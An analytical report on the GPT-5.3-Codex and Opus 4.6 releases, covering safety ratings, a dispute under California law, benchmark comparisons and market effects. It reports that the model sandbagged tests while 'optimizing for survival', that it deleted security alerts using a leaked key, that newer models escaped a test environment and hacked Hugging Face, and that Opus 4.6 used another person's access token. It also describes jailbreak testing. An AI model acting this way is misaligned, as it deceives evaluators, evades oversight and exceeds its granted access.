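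Of OpenAI's examples, debugging the training run is the most directly related to how the model was made. OpenAI already had a working model to test or sell when the log analysis and traffic management took place. It often credits "Codex" without saying which model was running it, and gives no estimate of the time saved. Landymore, in *OpenAI’s Latest AI Was Created Using “Itself,” Company Claims*, objected that, in plainer words, the model had helped human programmers with some of their tasks, which is a fair description of the examples OpenAI lists.

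OpenAI placed the model below its High threshold for AI self-improvement. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's policy for managing severe risks, defines that threshold as an effect like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI ruled this out using Monorepo-Bench and 20 problems that had each delayed a major project at the company by at least a day. For each problem, the model had to find the cause from the code and records of the time. GPT-5.3-Codex did slightly worse on these problems than GPT-5.2-Codex.

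Mowshowitz found that odd because the model was clearly better in use, and he raised the possibility of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Apollo Research had seen GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes do this on questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases its written reasoning included the phrase "optimizing for survival", in reference to avoiding limits on its release. There is no evidence that it did so on the 20 research problems, and its flat result on SWE-Bench Pro suggests instead that some skills had not improved.

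Apollo also found the model better than its predecessors at sabotaging AI research when told to, scoring it 0.88 out of 1, against 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. The tasks were short and did not test whether the model could hide the sabotage. Its rates of covert deception were low and similar to those of earlier models. OpenAI had used early versions of the model to diagnose test results, much as Anthropic had used Opus 4.6. Mowshowitz did not think OpenAI had adequately considered the risk of a model helping to build and check itself.

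### The first High rating for cybersecurity

The Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches High in any of them without safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. If a model reaches Critical, the level above High, OpenAI must stop development until it has worked out suitable protections.

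For cybersecurity, High means that a model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations." It could do so by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by finding and exploiting useful software weaknesses without human help. OpenAI predicted in its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* system card of November 2025 that models would soon cross this threshold.

OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had crossed it. The company applied the rating as a precaution, because the model was the first to pass its marks on three tests:

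- In professional capture-the-flag challenges, the model matched GPT-5.2-Codex.
- In CVE-Bench, which has models attack real web applications without seeing their code, it succeeded in 90% of runs, against 87%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three runs.
- In Cyber Range, a set of 15 simulated networks that a model must break into step by step, it solved 12 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex solved eight. One success in 16 attempts was enough to count.

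The first result seems to contradict the announcement, in which the capture-the-flag score rose by ten points. OpenAI does not explain the difference. The system card allows 12 attempts at each challenge. If the announcement's figure covers single attempts, the new model may have become more reliable without solving harder problems.

The model improved most clearly on Cyber Range, where it also behaved most strangely. In one scenario it set off so many alarms that the system stopped it from finishing. The model then searched the machine, found a key in an old log, used it to enter the alarm system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. OpenAI had left the key there by mistake. After the company closed the gap, the model kept trying similar tricks, but none worked.

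These networks had no human defenders and less clutter than real ones. Irregular, an outside security company, got more modest results. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 86% of Irregular's simulated network attacks, up from 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex, but did no better at finding weaknesses or avoiding detection. It solved none of the challenges in the company's test of multi-stage attacks. A precautionary rating seems right for such mixed evidence.

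OpenAI trained the model to refuse plainly harmful requests, such as stealing passwords, while still helping with security work that has honest uses. A fast program picks out conversations about cybersecurity, and a slower model assesses how dangerous each one is. OpenAI also keeps a record for each account and can warn, restrict or ban its owner. People who often do sensitive work, such as testing a client's defences, must prove their identity through OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme.

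The system may reroute requests it classifies as risky to GPT-5.2, even when the user is innocent. On a set of deliberately hard examples, the second model caught 89% of the dangerous responses, but only about a quarter of the responses it flagged were dangerous. Users who thought the system had misclassified them could report it or apply for trusted access.

Paid testers spent 1,375 hours trying to get past the safeguards with a universal jailbreak, a method of getting forbidden help with many different requests, and found six that worked completely. They attacked the second model alone, attached to earlier versions of Codex. The UK AI Security Institute took about ten hours to write a universal jailbreak, which succeeded on 78% of a set of forbidden requests when allowed 200 tries at each. OpenAI decided that these results should not delay the release, because account records and human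 review would still hinder attackers. Mowshowitz replied that testers who find six jailbreaks have surely missed others.

### Why developers had to wait

Paying ChatGPT subscribers could use GPT-5.3-Codex on the first day, but only inside Codex. OpenAI held back access through an API, which developers need so that their own products can send requests to the model. Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* that API access would have let people automate the model at scale, which is what makes AI cyberattacks worrying.

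The account records are also less useful with an API. If a thousand people use a developer's app, OpenAI sees one customer, and banning that customer would cut off every user because of one user's conduct. OpenAI planned to let developers attach an identifier for each end user to their requests.

The model began to reach the programming tools Cursor, GitHub and VS Code on 9 February. Three days later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) previewed a smaller version that wrote more than 1,000 tokens a second. Mowshowitz noted that it also had lower scores and a context window of only 128,000 tokens. OpenAI's *Changelog* dates general API access to 24 February, 19 days after the launch. So when investors first heard of GPT-5.3-Codex, an ordinary software company could use it to write code but could not sell a product that ran on it.

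OpenAI's page for the model lists a price of $1.75 per million tokens read, the same as for GPT-5.2-Codex, and $14 per million written. Reading 200,000 tokens and writing 20,000 would cost 63 cents, compared with $1.50 for Opus 4.6 at launch, though the two models may need different numbers of tokens for the same job. The context window is 400,000 tokens, which the billing program in the earlier example would have filled.

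### The complaint under California's AI safety law

Within a week of the release, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, a California law that had taken effect in January. SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a plan for preventing catastrophes, follow it, and not mislead people about it. Developers choose the plan themselves and may change it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, wrote that the penalties could run into millions of dollars and that this might be the law's first test.

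The complaint concerned OpenAI's own use of the model. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to have safeguards against misalignment before it makes large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity. A misaligned model works against its developers' intentions, for instance by deceiving them or sabotaging their research. The Midas Project said OpenAI had put no such safeguards in place.

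OpenAI replied that the safeguards were unnecessary. It had written in the system card that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require them only when High cybersecurity ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough to cause severe harm, without human direction. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability, and that the company was confident it had complied with the law.

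The framework does contain the words "in conjunction with", in its description of the risk that a model might escape OpenAI's controls. The requirement for safeguards is in the next column of the same table and is unconditional. OpenAI can argue that the description of the risk explains the requirement, but the plain reading favours its critics. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. OpenAI also published its clarification with the model, although it could have amended the framework beforehand.

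Even on OpenAI's reading, its case depends on the model lacking long-range autonomy, and the company admitted that it had no robust test for this. It relied on its experts' judgement and on proxy tests such as Terminal-Bench, where the model had just set a record. A US government testing centre had also seen the model make progress on difficult security problems over tens of hours. That falls short of the framework's definition of long-range autonomy, which covers a whole harmful operation, including deceiving people where necessary. But OpenAI had rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. Mowshowitz's argument that it should have treated autonomy the same way is the hardest for OpenAI to answer.

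OpenAI monitored its staff's use of Codex and took the results as a sign that the model had little tendency to misbehave. But the monitoring was done after the fact, and OpenAI acknowledged that it would not have been an adequate safeguard of the kind in dispute. The California Attorney General's office told Fortune it would enforce the state's laws but declined to confirm or deny an investigation.

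The argument returned in July 2026, after two newer OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the models had apparently worked independently for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now that OpenAI could no longer point to a lack of autonomy. The incident does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same abilities in February. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that in August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training.

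### Frontier, a platform for agents at work

OpenAI also announced Frontier on 5 February, and investors had more time to react to it than to GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI announces Frontier, an AI agent platform for enterprises* (Goldman, 2026) was published at 9 a.m. New York time, half an hour before the stock market opened and about four hours before GPT-5.3-Codex appeared.

Frontier is a platform for large companies to build, run and supervise AI agents. OpenAI's *Introducing OpenAI Frontier* (2026) argues that agents often fail at work because each one sees only part of the business. Frontier connects them to the customer database, the support desk, the data warehouse and other internal systems. Each agent has its own identity and permissions, as an employee would, and managers can see how well it is doing.

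If a customer's contract is about to end, an agent on Frontier could look up the contract in the sales software, check the support desk for unresolved complaints, and draft a renewal offer for a salesperson to approve. Its permissions might let it read prices but not change them.

Frontier can also run agents that a company has built itself or bought from other vendors. The first customers included State Farm, Uber and Thermo Fisher, as well as Intuit and Oracle, which sell business software themselves. Harvey, the legal startup, signed up as a partner. OpenAI offered to send its own engineers to help customers set up their agents, and reported large savings from earlier projects. It said one customer, which it did not name, had cut the time needed to find the cause of a failed hardware test from about four hours to a few minutes.

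Agents can use software without anyone logging in, which is a problem for the companies that sell it. Goldman wrote that if Frontier's agents could handle sales work this way, customers might see less reason to pay Salesforce for each seat. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said Frontier was meant to work with software vendors and could help them reach large customers.

OpenAI's Frontier needs programs such as Salesforce's because it draws on data that stays in them. Salesforce's software is often a company's system of record for its customers, meaning it holds the authoritative data about them. But Salesforce and Microsoft were also selling their own agents, built into their products, and Frontier competes directly with those. At launch, only a limited set of customers could use Frontier, and OpenAI promised wider access over the following months.

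## Outside tests and the direct comparison of the two models

Anthropic reported 65.4% for Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work done by typing commands, and claimed the highest score. About half an hour later, OpenAI reported 77.3% for GPT-5.3-Codex. The Decoder, a technology news site, called the 12-point lead significant by the standards of the time.

But the two companies had run the test differently. Outsiders who ran both models the same way found a lead about half as large, and Opus 4.6 scored higher on a different outside test.

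### How Terminal-Bench 2.0 works

Each of the 89 tasks takes place in a container, a closed-off computer environment with the files and programs the task needs. The model gets written instructions and a time limit. When it has finished, automatic checks examine the container's contents. Snorkel AI, which helped write the tasks, says in *Terminal-Bench 2.0* that these checks ignore the steps the model took.

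Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* gives the example of a task in which the model must train a program to classify Yelp reviews. The program must take up less than 150 megabytes and be right on at least 62% of unseen reviews. A model must pass every check to get credit for a task, so it gets no credit for a program that is accurate enough but takes up 160 megabytes.

Software engineering accounts for 26 of the tasks, and the others include system administration, security and data science. The test's creators rated four tasks easy, 55 medium and 30 hard.

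### A gap of about eleven tasks

The published scores convert to tasks as follows:

- Opus 4.6: 65.4% of 89 = 58.2 tasks
- GPT-5.3-Codex: 77.3% of 89 = 68.8 tasks
- difference: 10.6 tasks

The numbers aren't whole because a score can average several attempts at each task.

The largest problem with the comparison is that the two companies used different harnesses. Anthropic used Terminus 2, which the benchmark's developers made. *Opus 4.6 vs GPT Codex 5.3 vs GPT 5.4* points out that OpenAI used Codex, and warns against comparing the scores directly. Anthropic had found that OpenAI's previous coding model scored 7.2 points higher in Codex than in Terminus 2. If GPT-5.3-Codex gained as much from Codex, it would have scored about 70% in Terminus 2, and its lead over Opus 4.6 would have been under five points.

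Vals AI ran both models in Terminus 2. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 57 tasks and Opus 4.6 solved 52, a difference of 5.6 percentage points. This is the fairest comparison available, but each model had only one attempt at each task, so luck could explain much of the gap. Opus 4.5 with extended thinking turned off and OpenAI's later GPT-5.4 both tied with Opus 4.6 in the same test, which suggests that small differences in this ranking mean little. GPT-5.3-Codex was also much cheaper and faster, averaging 35 cents and eight and a half minutes a task, against $1.14 and 15 minutes for Opus 4.6.

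A good harness could add as much to a score as the whole published gap:

| Harness | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminus 2 | 65.4% | none given | Anthropic |
| Terminus 2 | 62.9% ± 2.7 | none given | public leaderboard, via TechInformed |
| Terminus 2 | 58.4% | 64.0% | Vals AI |
| Codex | none given | 77.3% | OpenAI |
| Capy | 75.3% | none given | public leaderboard, via Codesota |
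| SageAgent | none given | 78.4% ± 2.2 | public leaderboard, via Snorkel AI |

The Capy result comes from Codesota's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a copy of the public leaderboard. Opus 4.6 scored more than 12 points higher with Capy than its leaderboard score with Terminus 2. For this reason, Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* attributes each score to the model and harness together. Someone who pays for Codex gets OpenAI's harness with the model, so the 77.3% is a fair measure of that product. Anthropic didn't use Claude Code for its test, so its 65.4% doesn't measure Claude Code in the same way.

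Opus 4.6 scores 62.9% on the leaderboard, with a margin of error from 60.2% to 65.6%. Anthropic's figure comes from the same harness, and the two results are compatible within that margin. Vals AI reports a lower score of 58.4%, and LayerLens' *Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench (Terminus-2)* reports 58.8%.

Effort settings may account for some of the difference. Anthropic and OpenAI each tested their model at its highest setting, max for Opus 4.6 and xhigh for GPT-5.3-Codex, but those settings don't necessarily allow the same amount of reasoning. At medium effort, Opus 4.6 scored 61.1% in Anthropic's tests. Some harnesses also set or change the effort level in ways a tester can't correct.

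Benchmark scores also depend on the computing resources available. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Anthropic ran the benchmark with six resource allowances. Scores were six points higher with the largest allowance than with the smallest. For its Opus 4.6 result, Anthropic let tasks use up to three times the specified resources before cutting them off. That much headroom mostly prevents failures unrelated to the model's ability.

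Some of the tasks were faulty as well. In May 2026 Terminal-Bench (2026) released version 2.1, which repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. Nine had depended on things on the internet that had since changed, and eight had not allowed enough resources for every valid approach. In others the instructions did not match the checks. For example, one task asked for a query in one database language but checked for another. Of the combinations the team retested, Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained the most, 12.1%. The original version had therefore understated what Opus 4.6 could do in Anthropic's own product, and scores from the two versions are not comparable.

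GPT-5.3-Codex was probably the better model on this test, though a lead of about five points is better supported than one of twelve. It was certainly cheaper to run.

### Why 70% and 70.9% are not a tie

The headline figures for office work were close, at 70% for Opus 4.6 and 70.9% for GPT-5.3-Codex, but they measure different things. Opus 4.6 should beat GPT-5.2, another AI model, 70% of the time on GDPval-AA. GPT-5.3-Codex at least matched a human professional 70.9% of the time on OpenAI's GDPval.

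The tests take their tasks from the same source but score them on different scales. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (2026) gives Opus 4.6 an Elo rating of 1606. An Elo rating only compares a model with the others in the ranking, so it can't be converted into a success rate against people. Artificial Analysis also ran every model in Stirrup, its own harness, while OpenAI gave its model custom skills, which are extra instructions for particular kinds of work.

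Opus 4.6 may well be better at office work than GPT-5.3-Codex, but these two tests don't establish it. GPT-5.2 took both. GPT-5.3-Codex matched it on the test against professionals, and Opus 4.6 beat it by about 144 points on the test that compares models with each other. But two models that do equally well against professionals can still differ when a judge compares them directly, and GPT-5.3-Codex might have done better or worse than GPT-5.2 in Stirrup.

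Opus 4.6 also cost more to test than any model Artificial Analysis had previously run on GDPval-AA. It used about 160 million tokens on the 220 tasks, or roughly 730,000 per task, partly because it corrected its slides and documents after looking at images of them.

### Indexes that combine many tests

The research group Epoch AI merges the results of many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The numbers have no meaning by themselves, but they allow comparisons between models that took different tests. Epoch AI gave these estimates for the two models, with ranges that should contain the true value nine times out of ten:

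| Model | Index | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 156.2 | 153.7 to 159.7 |
| Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 153.3 to 156.6 |

GPT-5.3-Codex set a record on the index, but the score ranges overlap so much that the order could easily be the reverse. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the model's 1.2-point lead equaled about a month of progress.

Epoch AI's page on Opus 4.6, as it stood in November 2026, gives the model a score of 156 and ranks it second of 155 models at release. The same page gives GPT-5.2 a score of 157, though the estimates above put it nearly two points behind Opus 4.6. Epoch must have revised its estimates, since the models hadn't changed. A difference of a point or two on this index therefore means little.

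An index also doesn't show a model's particular strengths. Opus 4.6 solved 21% of Epoch's chess puzzles and GPT-5.2 solved 60%. On the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, Opus 4.6 scored 27% and GPT-5.2 scored 46%. Neither test is much help in judging whether a model can maintain a company's billing program. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well models repair faults in open-source software, Epoch measured 79% for Opus 4.6, close to the 80.8% Anthropic had reported.

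Artificial Analysis's own index is a weighted average of ten benchmarks chosen largely for their resemblance to real work. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reported that Opus 4.6 had the highest score of any model tested by then, although it came first on only three of the ten benchmarks: GDPval-AA, a harder set of terminal tasks, and a set of unpublished physics problems. GPT-5.3-Codex had probably not been tested yet, since OpenAI kept it out of the API until 24 February and most outside testers need an API to run thousands of tasks. The result is therefore good evidence that Opus 4.6 beat the models of 2025, but very little evidence of how it compares with GPT-5.3-Codex.

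### METR's time horizons

METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do by themselves, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which a model should succeed half the time. METR estimates it in four steps:

1. Skilled professionals do the tasks while METR times them. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of their successful times, a kind of average that a few very slow attempts do not distort much.
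2. The model attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the time horizon.

METR added both models to its time-horizon estimates on 20 February. OpenAI had given it API access to GPT-5.3-Codex. Aigazine reported estimates of about 6.5 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex and about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, the longest METR had published, with a 95% range from six hours to nearly 98. On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), from April, puts Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours.

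The range is so wide because METR had few tasks long enough to make the model fail. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the curve crosses 50% somewhere beyond them, and small changes in the data move that point a long way. METR now warns that it can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* criticised these margins, and in a discussion of the post, a commenter who wrote as one of METR's testers accepted that Opus 4.6 was beyond what the tasks could accurately measure.

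The same commenter argued that differences between models are still generally significant. Much of the uncertainty comes from the tasks, which are the same for every model, so an error in a task's length tends to move all the estimates together. On that argument, Opus 4.6 probably had the longer horizon, even though the estimate for GPT-5.3-Codex falls inside the range for Opus 4.6. Nobody can say with confidence whether the horizon for Opus 4.6 was twice as long.

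This reverses the order on Terminal-Bench. Speed may be one reason, because Terminal-Bench stops a model when its time runs out, and Opus 4.6 took nearly twice as long as GPT-5.3-Codex on each task in Vals AI's test.

GPT-5.3-Codex's time horizon of 6.5 hours refers to how long the tasks would take a person. AI agents are typically several times faster at the tasks they complete. Aigazine made a common mistake in explaining the figure as a window within which the model could finish half the assignments. A time horizon also does not measure how long an agent can work unattended.

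A 12-hour horizon also does not mean that a model can do half of what an employee does in 12 hours. METR's professionals were new to each task, and someone who already knew the program would have needed less time. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Unlike most jobs, each has clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic checks.

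The 50% is also an average over different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A customer would need to know which third a job belonged to before letting an agent do it unsupervised.

### Delegation and close supervision

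Some developers came to see Opus 4.6 as the model to delegate to and GPT-5.3-Codex as the one to supervise closely. The companies had encouraged this view. Anthropic said its early users had noticed that Opus 4.6 worked well "autonomously without hand-holding," and OpenAI called its model "an interactive collaborator" that gives frequent updates as it works.

The users Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in his review of GPT-5.3-Codex valued being able to redirect it. Its speed also suited that way of working, since a developer watching an agent has to wait for it. The longer time horizon of Opus 4.6 fits the other half of the description.

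However, the division was only rough. OpenAI found in early testing that GPT-5.3-Codex got more done in each turn and asked fewer clarifying questions, which suits someone who wants to delegate. Anthropic staff had seen Opus 4.6 use a colleague's access token without permission, so a developer who let it work unsupervised had reason to limit its access.

Experienced developers also judge code by standards that automatic checks miss. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* reports that open-source maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, either for poor quality or for breaking the project's conventions. SlopCode Bench, which Snorkel AI lists among its benchmarks, tests agents on software whose requirements keep changing. OpenAI's GPT-5.3, presumably the Codex version, scored 26% on it, and the leader, GPT-5.5, scored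 28%.

### Overtaken within weeks

GPT-5.3-Codex held Epoch's record for 28 days, until OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro took it on 5 March. In *Introducing GPT‑5.4*, OpenAI reported that the new generation matched or beat professionals in 83.0% of GDPval comparisons, up from 70.9%. But OpenAI's score for GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 was 75.1%, about two points below GPT-5.3-Codex.

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April, ten weeks after Opus 4.6. That spring its Claude Mythos Preview, available only to selected organisations, scored 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, according to *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a page of notes on the benchmark. Opus 4.6 had scored 65.4% in the same harness, Terminus 2.

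By June, Vals AI had stopped running new models on the benchmark because scores had become too high to distinguish the models, though it kept version 2.1 going until the autumn. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) puts Claude Opus 5.5 first in October with 87.64% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second with 87.27%, a difference of a third of one task. Harder versions have followed, and on Terminal-Bench 4.1 Snorkel AI puts Copilot Fusion first with 71.2%, ahead of Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, both with 65.8%.

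By November 2026, Opus 4.6 had dropped to 37th of the 240 models on Epoch's index. Its score was 17 points below the highest on the index page, which was 173. Epoch reported in its 11 November newsletter that Fable 5.2 held the record at 174, and on 17 November that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Anthropic may retire Opus 4.6 from 5 February 2027, one year after its release.

The two companies again released models on the same day, 22 September 2026. Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and minutes later OpenAI released two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Riley, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI counters*).

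This time both companies cut their prices. Anthropic charged 20% less for Opus 5.5 than for Opus 5, and OpenAI charged half as much for Sol and Luna as for their previous versions. Opus 5.5 also scored 138 points higher than Opus 5 on a newer version of GDPval-AA, which implies it would win about 69% of comparisons. Anthropic said one tester had used Opus 5.5 to convert a 680,000-line program in under a day.

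A request with 200,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens cost $1.50 with Opus 4.6 in February and 63 cents at the price OpenAI set for GPT-5.3-Codex. At the September prices, the same request cost $1.20 with Opus 5.5, 60 cents with Sol and 3 cents with Luna.

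## Why a better agent could make a software company worth less

Investors had several reasons to think that better agents would hurt companies that sell software and data. Customers might employ fewer people, build their own tools, work through an agent instead of the vendor's screens, or find a cheaper rival. A model might also do the analysis that data companies sell. These risks affect different companies, and a good argument against one may not address the others.

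### Fewer employees and fewer seats

Suppose a customer with 1,000 seats at $100 a month needs fewer people once it has agents, and gives up 20% of the seats.

- before the cut: 1,000 × $100 × 12 = $1.2 million a year
- after the cut: 800 × $100 × 12 = $960,000 a year
- price per seat that brings back the old revenue: $1.2 million ÷ 800 ÷ 12 = $125 a month

If a customer cuts its seats by 20%, the vendor has to raise the price per seat by 25% to keep the same revenue, because it has fewer seats to spread the increase over. If the customer gave up half its seats, the price would have to double.

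A vendor can become worth less even if no customer lays anyone off. Vendors grow partly because their customers hire, so a vendor loses some growth when a customer that used to add 3% to its staff every year stops hiring. Customers also pay for seats that nobody uses. Kahn (2026), in *AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI aren't killing SaaS*, likened the industry to gyms, whose best customers are often the members who never come. A company that reviews its accounts because of AI may find idle seats to cancel before an agent has done any work.

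Vendors with many users in sales, support or administration have the most to lose. Paul Wick, chief investment officer at Seligman Investments, told Struta (2026), a reporter at S&P Global, that job cuts at large corporations, which reduce the number of seats vendors can sell, were a further burden on software companies whose growth had already slowed. He also said there was no real sign of corporations replacing large vendors with tools built in-house.

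The vendors responded by changing what they charge for. Salesforce began offering unlimited use of Agentforce, its platform for AI agents, at a fixed price. ServiceNow, whose software runs technical support and staff processes for large companies, started charging for some of its agents by use or by the value they produce. Microsoft added usage charges to the monthly per-user fee for the product customers use to build their own agents.

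If the customer in the example took the $240,000 it had saved on seats and spent it on the vendor's agents, the vendor's revenue would return to its earlier level, but its profit probably would not. *The Headless Firm* (2026) points out that an ordinary program costs very little to supply to one more user, whereas an AI feature costs money every time someone uses it. Kahn also expected vendors to lose some of the easy income from unused seats.

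Most vendors still depend on seats. *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (2026), a study of AI pricing from October, found that established software companies were keeping their seat charges and adding usage charges. Seat losses therefore remain a danger, though they may not have started. Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, said in August that seats for Agentforce and the messaging service Slack had grown.

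### Customers who build their own tools

Coding agents make software cheaper to write, so a customer might stop renting a program and have an agent write a replacement. People often call this vibe coding, which means making software by describing it to an AI.

Simple products are the easiest to replace this way. Built In's *SaaSpocalypse Now* gives as examples forms on top of a spreadsheet, status trackers, calculators, and automation that follows if-then rules. Some software executives agreed, including Bill McDermott, who runs ServiceNow. He told Fortune (2026) a week before the new models came out that "feature SaaS" would be automated, but insisted that his own company did not belong in that category.

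A system of record, such as a payroll program, is much harder to replace. The program holds each employee's salary, tax details and bank account, and the company treats its version as the correct one. It controls who may see or change a salary, and it logs changes for the auditors. Over the years it has collected rules for awkward cases, such as an employee who moves to another country halfway through a month. Other programs take their figures from it. An agent could write a pay calculator in an afternoon, but the company would still have to reproduce everything else and move its data across without missing a payday.

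The research firm Gartner made this distinction in a note on 5 February. According to Nolan, its analysts wrote that Cowork and its plugins could disrupt "task-level knowledge work" but could not replace the applications that manage critical operations. *Anthropic's Claude Cowork Continues to Complement, Not Displace, Legal-Specific AI Applications* (Audet, Wicks and Friedmann, 2026), which Gartner published later that month, took the same view of legal software.

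Economists and a historian gave further reasons why firms buy software rather than write it themselves. The Economist's *Why software stocks like Salesforce, Workday, SAP and ServiceNow are getting pummelled* reports that American firms kept about 30% of their software investment in-house in the mid-1990s, and that the share has since halved. It also cites work by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard, who found that AI raised programmers' output only at companies that sell software. In Kahn's article on whether AI would kill SaaS, James Cortada, a historian of technology, compared having AI code a payroll system to changing a tyre on a moving car. Lorenz Ekerdt, an economist at Stony Brook, told Kahn he expected more niche software but thought the same vendors would make it, since they already have the security rules and code reviews.

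The investor Jamin Ball agreed about the near future, writing in Clouded Judgement's *Software Is Dead...Again...For Real this Time...Maybe?* (2026) that he did not consider vibe coding a real risk in the short term. He described the head of a very large business who was moving to SAP's software and would not have his own engineers build a substitute, even though he did not think SAP's software was modern. But Ball also thought that a year later, models might be able to build what they could not yet build. One reader objected that an agent does not start from nothing, because it can assemble a customer database from well-tested open-source parts.

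Gartner's distinction is therefore a strong reply for payroll, accounting and similar software, at least for some years, but it does not help the maker of a status tracker. *The Customer Is the Builder* (October 2026) examines whether software that companies build themselves is replacing paid products, and finds that an increase in building is not enough to show that it is.

Customers can also gain from coding agents without building anything. Oliver Hart, a Nobel laureate in economics, suggested to Kahn that some companies might experiment with their own software just to get better terms from a vendor. The threat to build has to be believable, and a better coding agent makes it more so. But Hart also said AI should make it cheaper for vendors to adapt their products to each customer, which gives customers less reason to build.

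### Agents in front of the screen

After a call with a customer, a salesperson normally opens Salesforce, finds the customer's page and fills in a form. With an agent, the salesperson can describe the call and let the agent make the entry. Salesforce still stores the record, but the salesperson works in Claude or ChatGPT.

This matters to Salesforce even if its customer never cancels. A company whose staff have spent years learning a program's menus has a reason not to switch. *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox* (Dubach, 2026) recounts an argument by Ali Ghodsi, chief executive of the data company Databricks, that this protection disappears once people can give instructions in ordinary language. People who rarely open a program may not need a seat. A vendor also sells its newer products, including its own agents, mostly to people who already work in its software. Kahn thought some customers would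 choose Claude Cowork over an upgrade to Agentforce or Microsoft 365 Copilot, and that this would hold back the vendors' growth.

Ball called this "front door" risk and took it far more seriously than vibe coding. He expected most of the new value to go to agents, with older software running in the background, and guessed that perhaps one in ten established companies would share in the growth. *Anthropic Pushes Claude Deeper Into Knowledge Work* (Bousquette, 2026) quotes Scott White, Anthropic's head of enterprise products, describing the company's Cowork product as "sort of a front door for work."

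Jensen Huang of Nvidia gave the best-known reply. He dismissed investors' fears on 3 February, saying a robot would obviously use existing tools rather than reinvent them, TechCentral reported. That spring he told a podcast that even a humanoid robot would look up the manual and use the microwave in the kitchen, according to The Decoder's *The idea that AI will destroy software is "ridiculous"*.

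Huang is probably right that agents will use existing software. Anthropic's executives also described Claude as connecting to SaaS products and operating them, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic expands Cowork plugins across enterprise functions*. That is a good reason to expect customers to keep their software, but a vendor that charges by the seat could still lose revenue, because one agent using one seat can do the work of several employees. The vendor needs a way to charge for what the agent does, and by the time it finds one, the agent's developer may have the closer relationship with the customer.

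Dubach borrows a distinction from the fund manager Janus Henderson between systems of record and systems of engagement, where the screen is most of the product. He counts simple customer support, basic analytics and content creation as systems of engagement, and thinks investors should have worried only about those. The distinction doesn't fit Salesforce well, because it holds customers' records and also charges for the screens in which people read and edit them. Salesforce could keep the records and still lose much of its business from the screens.

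Salesforce itself moved partly in this direction in August, when it and Anthropic announced Claudeforce, which lets salespeople work with Salesforce through Claude. Forrester, a research firm, welcomed it as a first chance for salespeople to work outside the program's fixed screens, while Salesforce still enforced permissions and business rules underneath. Sonnenfeld, Tian and Henriques (2026), in *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't*, read the deal as a sign of Salesforce's growing power, since agents need the data it holds. But the deal also fits Ball's prediction, because the user talks to Claude, even though Salesforce is still in use, as Huang said it would be.

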